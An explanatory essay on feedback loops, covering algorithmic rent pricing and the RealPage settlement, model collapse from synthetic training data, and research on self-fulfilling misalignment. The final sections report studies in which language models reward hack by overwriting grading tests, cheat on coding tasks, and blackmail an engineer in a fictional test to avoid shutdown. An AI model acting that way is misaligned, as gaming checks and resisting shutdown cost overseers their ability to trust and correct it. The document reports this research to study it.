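Software can raise rents by coordinating landlords, even if it never learns from new leases. Suppose two buildings each have 100 tenants paying $1,500 a month. If only one landlord raises the rent by $50, five tenants leave, four of them for the other building, and the landlord's monthly income falls from $150,000 to $147,250. If the software recommends the increase to both landlords and both follow it, those four tenants have no cheaper building to move to. Each landlord then loses only one tenant and earns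 $153,450.

Sharing data can also change rents without coordination, because landlords who know more about demand may each set a different rent than they otherwise would. In the preliminary paper *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) set out to separate this "information effect" from a "collusion effect".

To measure the data loop, researchers would need changes in recommendations that were unrelated to demand, like Zillow's algorithm updates. A brief search found no such study for rents, and the existing estimates concern coordination.

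### How much the software has raised rents

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) compared American buildings with and without pricing software from 2005 to 2019. During the 2008–2010 recession, landlords who used the software charged lower rents than other landlords and filled more of their flats. During the recovery, they charged more and had more empty flats. The lower rents in the recession suggest that the software helped landlords respond to the market, since coordination would have kept rents up.

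Other results point towards coordination. In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. If the software had only helped landlords respond faster to demand, rents and occupancy would have moved in the same direction. Higher costs in those neighbourhoods could also produce this pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim built a statistical model of how renters in ten cities choose a home.

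With that model, they worked out what each landlord's costs would have to be if landlords maximised their own profits, and if users of the same software maximised their joint profits. They then tested which set of costs was more plausible. For the period before RealPage bought its main competitor in 2017, the test favoured the joint-profit assumption for users of the same software, but it found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different software. The test shows which assumption fits the rents better, but it can't show that landlords agreed on anything or how the software might have produced the result.

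The paper estimates that coordination raised the rent of flats priced with the software by an average of $25 a month in 2019. It puts the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for the 4.2 million flats it counts comes to $1.26 billion. Calder-Wang and Kim's slides for a government conference, dated six days after the paper, give $53 a month instead. Average rent in their ten-city sample was $1,431, so $25 is about 2% of rent and $53 is about 4%. Such estimates depend heavily on how readily renters leave when rents rise.

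The White House's Council of Economic Advisers reached a higher figure in 2024. It estimated that the software added $70 a month to rents in buildings that used it, and cost renters more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by the housing charity NLIHC. The council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) explains that the calculation used an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work. In that version, a building lost 4.79% of its demand if it alone raised its rent by 1%, while a 1% rise across all buildings reduced demand by 1.93%. For each area, the council chose a value between these two based on the share of flats priced with the software. This estimates what coordination would cost, so it is not separate evidence that landlords coordinated.

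Some economists expect the effect to be small because blocks of flats are usually almost full, according to an article published by PYMNTS that draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol. In the two-building example, if the second building had no empty flats, the four tenants could not move there. The first landlord could then profitably raise the rent alone, and would gain little from coordinating.

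RealPage denies that its software raised rents. Its lawyer says in The Independent's *DOJ touts victory for renters as deal is reached over ‘secret algorithm’* that the confidential data led to lower rents and fewer empty flats, because tenants typically pay less than the advertised rent. If so, software that used only advertised rents might recommend higher rents.

### The legal outcome

The Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, and a federal judge approved their settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no damages under the agreement. North Carolina is continuing its own case, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

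Renters have separately settled with 41 landlords and management companies for $359.9 million. International Business Times UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that a court gave final approval on 15 October 2026 and that the renters' claims against RealPage continue. The payments will reflect estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the court has not ruled on whether they overcharged anyone.

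The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains the detailed rules for RealPage's software. Four of them directly affect the data loop:

| Rule for other owners' confidential data | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|
| The software may not use them when it calculates a rent, with narrow exceptions | Closes the fastest route between competitors |
| Training data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases | Delays feedback |
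| Rents may train only the model that predicts renewals after a landlord approves an offer | Keeps these rents out of estimates of the market rent |
| The three existing models may not identify geographic effects smaller than a state | Dilutes the influence of one city's rents |

If a copy of the database is at least 16 months old, the leases in it count as inactive. The Department of Justice chose this limit because most leases last 12 months and only about 7% last longer. RealPage must also retrain any model that used data the rules no longer allow. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

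### What a limit on training data does

Delaying the data does not by itself change k or the fixed point. Suppose a model's estimate of market rents is 10% too high and k is 0.5. If the model learns from last month's leases, the error halves every month and falls to about 0.6% after four months. If it learns from leases signed a year earlier, the same reduction takes four years. If k were 1.2, the error would grow about ninefold in a year of monthly feedback, but only by a fifth with the one-year delay. An age limit therefore slows a runaway loop but also makes ordinary mistakes last longer.

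The geographic limit can reduce k. If one city provides a fifth of a state's records, a 10% rise in its rents raises the state average by only 2%. But if the software raises rents by 10% in every city at once, the state average rises by 10%.

The ban on using competitors' confidential data to calculate rents may matter more than the age limit. Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims* reports that RealPage had previously said it trained its models on older data. In another Bisnow article, the law professor Eleanor Fox calls the settlement "a green light for a lot of collaboration through an intermediary", since RealPage can still combine its customers' older data.

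The software can still use a landlord's own current leases and any public information, including competitors' advertised rents. If those competitors use the same software, the rent it recommends for one building can influence its recommendation for another once the first landlord advertises a flat at that rent.

The settlement restricts the software's design as well as its data, because a program limited to old data could still recommend rents that maximise landlords' joint profits. The software must be able to recommend rents as far below the normal range as above it, landlords must set their own limits for automatic acceptance, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting a recommended rent.

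## Models retrained on data they have influenced

RealPage's models learn from leases whose rents its software recommended. Language models, which predict text, can get into a similar loop because developers train them largely on text from the internet, some of which language models wrote.

Model output returns to the training data by two routes. The direct route is synthetic data, meaning training data generated by a model. Some developers use it deliberately. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) notes that they already train on trillions of tokens and that machine-written text is a tempting substitute as human text runs short. Synthetic data can also get in by accident, when someone posts a chatbot's answer on a website and a developer later collects the page.

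Models can also influence their training data indirectly, through people. A student who picks up a phrase or an opinion from a chatbot may repeat it in an essay, which then counts as human text because a human wrote it.

### Mixing real text with model output

Hardt extends his stable-signal analysis to the direct route. Suppose a fraction λ (lambda) of each new training set comes from the last model and the rest is new human text. With unlimited data and perfect training, the new model reproduces the probabilities in this mixture:

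next model = (1 − λ) × real text + λ × last model

This is the retraining equation with k equal to λ. Its fixed point is the distribution of the real text, and each round multiplies the initial error by λ. Suppose people follow a certain phrase with the word "fine" 20% of the time, but the first model gives "fine" a probability of 30%. If λ is 0.9, the next three models give it 29%, 28.1% and 27.3%. After 22 rounds the error has fallen from ten percentage points to about one, even though nine-tenths of every training set was synthetic.

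The share of real text can even shrink from round to round, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit. If real text makes up half of the first training set, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on, the error falls tenfold in nine rounds. But if the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and half the initial error never goes away.

If λ is 1, the model learns only from itself. Then k is 1 and s is 0, so every model is a fixed point, whether or not it is accurate, just as every split of patrols is a fixed point in the policing example with equal crime rates.

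Developers rarely throw old data away, so Hardt also considers a pool that keeps everything. If each addition to the pool is 10% real, the error falls roughly as t to the power −0.1, where t is the number of rounds. The decline is slow because each new batch of real text makes up a smaller share of the growing pool. A tenfold fall takes about ten billion rounds, compared with 22 when each training set contains only new human text and the last model's output. If half of each addition is real, the exponent is −0.5 and a tenfold fall takes about 100 rounds.

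On these figures, a developer would do better to discard old data. However, they leave out sampling noise, which can reverse the comparison.

### What finite samples do

As in the earlier loops, each model passes on the chance errors of its finite training sample to the next.

The normal distribution, or bell curve, is a simple example of this because it has only two parameters, a mean and a variance. Suppose a researcher draws 100 values from a normal distribution, fits a new normal distribution to them, draws 100 values from the new one, and repeats. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters that make the sample most probable. It estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. The values lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so the estimate is on average 1% too low. Each round therefore multiplies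 the expected variance by 0.99, and after 100 rounds it is 37% of the original variance.

That figure is an average over many runs, and a few runs that keep a large variance raise it. In the median run, only about 13% of the original variance remains. The mean also shifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over 100 rounds, so the last model is both too narrow and centred in the wrong place. With 10,000 values per round instead of 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds would still be about 99% of the original.

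In text, the same process removes rare topics. Suppose a model mentions a disease in an average of one in every 1,000 documents it generates, and the next model learns only from 1,000 of those documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, if the new model reproduces the frequencies in its training set, it will never mention the disease, and neither will any model trained only on its output.

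Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this kind of decline "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three errors that build up over the generations: sampling error, error from a model too simple to represent the data, and error from a training procedure that fails to find the best version of the model.

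Researchers have observed collapse in image generators, code generators, and language models, according to *SynthSentry* (2026). Language models can stay fluent while their facts get worse, so a casual reader may miss the damage. *SynthSentry* also cites theoretical work in which rare cases disappear entirely, as the disease does in the example, instead of all cases fading evenly.

### Keeping the old data

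Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the error stays bounded if new synthetic data are added to the old data instead of replacing them. The original real data then remain in every training set.

Estimating a single average shows why this helps. Suppose the first batch contains 100 real observations, and each later batch contains 100 values generated around the latest estimate, with the correct spread. If each estimate uses only the latest batch, every round adds a full new sampling error. If it uses all the batches so far, the second batch's sampling error counts for only a half, the third's for a third, and so on. The squared errors then add up to

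1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the squared error of the first estimate. However many terms there are, this sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the typical error after 100 batches, where 1 is the typical error of the first estimate.

| Data behind each estimate | Typical error after 100 batches | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only, all synthetic | 10 | Grows without limit |
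| Latest batch only, 10% real | 2.3 | Stays at 2.3 |
| All batches, only the first one real | 1.28 | Stays at 1.28 |
| All batches, later ones 10% real | 0.88 | Falls very slowly towards zero |
| All batches, all real | 0.1 | Falls towards zero |

With sampling noise, keeping old data works better in this example than discarding them, the opposite of what the noiseless formulas suggested. The old data add stability by averaging out the random variation in each batch.

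The third row also shows that error can stay bounded without the estimate converging to the truth. The pool holds 10,000 observations, but its estimate is slightly worse than the first, which used 100. More rounds will not improve it, because 9,900 of the observations carry no new information. An analyst who mistook all 10,000 for real data would expect an error of 0.1, but the actual error is about 13 times larger. Gao and colleagues' confidence intervals address the same problem of error inherited from earlier rounds.

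*Context Collapse* (2026) proves a similar contrast for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. When new synthetic data replace the old data, the error on new cases grows without limit, with probability one, but the expected error stays bounded when the new data are added to the old.

### How much human data is enough

By 2026, researchers disagreed less about whether collapse can happen than about which conditions prevent it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists three that matter in earlier research: the quality of the first model, the share of real data kept, and how the size of the training set changes. Increasing the size of the training set can be enough to keep the normal distribution from collapsing. If the researcher doubles the sample every round, from 100 values to 200 and then 400, the losses shrink so quickly that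 about 98% of the expected variance remains, however many rounds follow, without any new real data.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier research implied, and cites evidence that adding a small, fixed proportion of real data is not enough. This seems to contradict Hardt's conclusion that a relatively small amount of real data stabilises training, but his models reproduce their training data perfectly, while real models make new errors in every round.

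Those new errors matter most when they are always in the same direction. Suppose a flaw in the training method raises the probability of "fine" by half a point each time. With λ at 0.9, the next model inherits nine-tenths of the error and adds another half point. The error settles at 0.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 5 points, ten times what a single training run adds. Random errors of the same size would grow only 2.3-fold, because they partly cancel. Keeping all the old data does not eliminate a systematic error. If only the first batch is real, the error reaches about 2.6 points after 100 rounds and continues to grow more and more slowly.

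Research on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, finds that they drift systematically when retrained on their own output. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses retraining with a fixed share of new real images in each round. It shows that one technical shortcut, stopping the mathematical process at a finite point, is enough to move the model progressively away from the real data. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model trained with 10% new data per round also drifted, but its output became more spread out, so loss of variety is not the only sign of collapse.

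Developers can also choose which synthetic data to keep. If a program runs each piece of generated code and discards the code that fails its tests, the tests add information that the model did not have, and errors are less likely to survive into the next round. But biased selection can make things worse. For example, people who post only the most striking images from a generator leave the ordinary ones out of later training sets. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a 2026 result that biased selection can speed up collapse. The paper also studies how a program chooses, before training, which features a model may use. If synthetic data lead the program to drop a feature that matters, fitting the model more carefully afterwards cannot restore it.

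All of these conditions are hard to check, because developers don't know exactly how much of their text is synthetic. *SynthSentry* points out that earlier studies of collapse describe its course but offer no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated. A detector could help when model-written text enters the training data directly, but not when the text is by people who have adopted a model's views.

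### When people adopt the model's judgements

Glickman and Sharot (2025) tested this indirect route in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In one task, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, and their answers had a slight bias. An AI system trained on those answers had a larger bias. New participants who worked with the system became more biased, and the effect was stronger than when people worked with other people. They often did not realise how much the system had influenced them. But an accurate system improved people's judgements.

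Whether such a bias would keep growing depends on k, the factor by which the AI system amplifies the bias in its training data multiplied by the share of the system's bias that people adopt. Suppose people start with a bias of 3 points, the system doubles the bias in its training data, and people add 40% of the system's bias to their original 3 points. Then k is 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, and people's bias settles at 3 / (1 − 0.8), or 15 points. If people add 60%, k is 1.2 and the bias grows until something else stops it.

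The experiments show that both effects exist, but they tracked the bias only from people to an AI system and then to new people, not through many generations of retraining. Quick judgements in a laboratory may also be easier to shift than opinions people have held for years. Outside the laboratory, people can check an answer against other sources, which would lower k.

Beliefs can lock in even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose 40% of people hold a belief, and a model endorses it in 70% of its answers. In each round, a tenth of the public copy the model's answers, and the next model learns half from what people believed at the start of the round and half from the last model. After one round, 43% of people hold the belief and the model endorses it 55% of the time. Both figures eventually reach 45%.

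In Hardt's mixture, the model's starting error disappears because new human text always comes from the same source. Here the people have changed too, so there is no stable signal to return to, and the model's initial 70% permanently affects what both end up with. If people rechecked their own evidence in each round, their views would keep pulling the model towards the original 40%. Lock-in is therefore a greater danger for beliefs that people rarely test, such as views about history or morals, than for beliefs about tomorrow's weather.

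*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop entrenches existing beliefs, including false ones, and reduces the diversity of opinion. Qiu and colleagues tested this with simulations in which language models played the users, and with records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. In the records, diversity fell suddenly after the release of new versions and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence that the loop caused the drop, because a new version can attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks. People who type similar requests also do not necessarily hold similar beliefs. Simulated users may be more or less easily persuaded than real ones.

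### Predictions about AI that AI systems learn from

Language models learn from text that includes novels about murderous computers and research papers warning that AI systems will deceive their developers. A model trained on these predictions might come to behave as they describe. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment", a term from Alex Turner's 2025 post *self fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our ai*. A misaligned system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

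*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) reported an experiment in which models from the AI company Anthropic were trained on documents about how its model Claude behaves. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers generated documents claiming that Claude often does this, without including any examples. Further training on these documents raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% in the largest model, and from 4.1% to 7.2% in a model called Haiku. Documents claiming that Claude never does it lowered the rates to 3.5% and 2.9%. Two of the smaller models did not fully follow this pattern.

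The researchers then gave the Haiku models more realistic post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to behave as an assistant. This removed nearly all of the increase in the most serious behaviour, such as overwriting the tests that graded the model's code. Some smaller effects remained.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* takes this as a reason to expect little effect in real life. It adds that concentrating documents at the end of training makes them far more prominent than they would be among the rest of the internet. In the comments on Turner's post, someone likewise said the next step was to scatter such text through the ordinary training data and see whether the effect stayed strong.

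### Training models from scratch

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. The first version had ordinary internet text. The second and third had the same text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for the second version and behaving well for the third. For the fourth, a filter removed most text about AI.

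The researchers then put each model in the role of an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 imagined situations. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of these. The other 1,503, based on a textbook, tested whether the effects carried over to situations the documents had not covered.

| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices in situations like those in the documents | Bad choices in other situations |
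|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding predictions of bad behaviour had a small effect, and only in situations like those in the documents. Adding predictions of good behaviour had a much larger effect, which carried over to the other situations. Removing text about AI also helped, but the filter removed neutral discussion as well as negative, so the improvement does not show how much harm the negative predictions had done.

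After post-training, and with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with the positive documents. The model trained on more text about badly behaved AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But they also found that some ways of adding the negative documents late in training left a lasting increase in bad choices.

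The tests were simple two-way choices, and the models were far smaller than leading ones. Each version was expensive to train, so the researchers could not repeat the runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. Adding positive documents took little extra training, though. Using them only in the last 1% of the initial training gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from using them throughout.

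### Larger models and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tried the same documents on a model the size of its o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between the initial training on general text and post-training. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another trained on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then had the same training in reasoning but no safety training, which might have hidden differences between them.

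On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad documents mostly behaved similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on the bad documents did better than the one trained on the good ones. In tasks where the models acted on their own, such as impossible coding problems where a model might cheat, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of document about AI safety may make the subject more prominent to a model, and notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few to have a larger effect.

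Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. The researchers think safety training had covered ordinary conversations but not situations where the model acts on its own, so the model fell back on what its earlier training had taught it to expect of an AI system, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account.

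Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

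This shows that new text can improve behaviour, but not that old text caused the problem. A drug can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of the drug. To test whether the old text was the cause, researchers would have to train a comparable model without the science fiction. Anthropic's public statement was firmer than the research. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company as believing the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

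The difference between the OpenAI and Anthropic results may come from the documents. OpenAI's documents described AI systems choosing one action over another and explained why, while Anthropic's also set out the principles and character it wants Claude to have. The models, later training and tests also differed, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered.

Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose initial training came before Anthropic published its blackmail test, so the models could not have read about it. Later models can learn from what people write about earlier models' misbehaviour, which is the other half of the loop. None of these experiments measured how much text a given amount of misbehaviour produces, so k is unknown. Suppose a 10-point rise in bad choices led people to write enough about it to make up another 0.1% of the training data. If the effect of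 such text is proportional to its amount, the 6-point increase that Tice and colleagues got by adding about 1% throughout training implies a further rise of 0.6 points. Then k would be 0.06, and the loop would settle quickly. Before post-training, adding the documents late had a larger effect than adding them throughout, so k could be higher.

Later training can also outweigh what a model has read. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used models of up to 110 billion parameters to choose crews for imaginary trading ships. Before learning the task, one model read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of ethical rules. It then learned from 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the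 researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often, so a developer who only asked the model about its motives would have missed the change.
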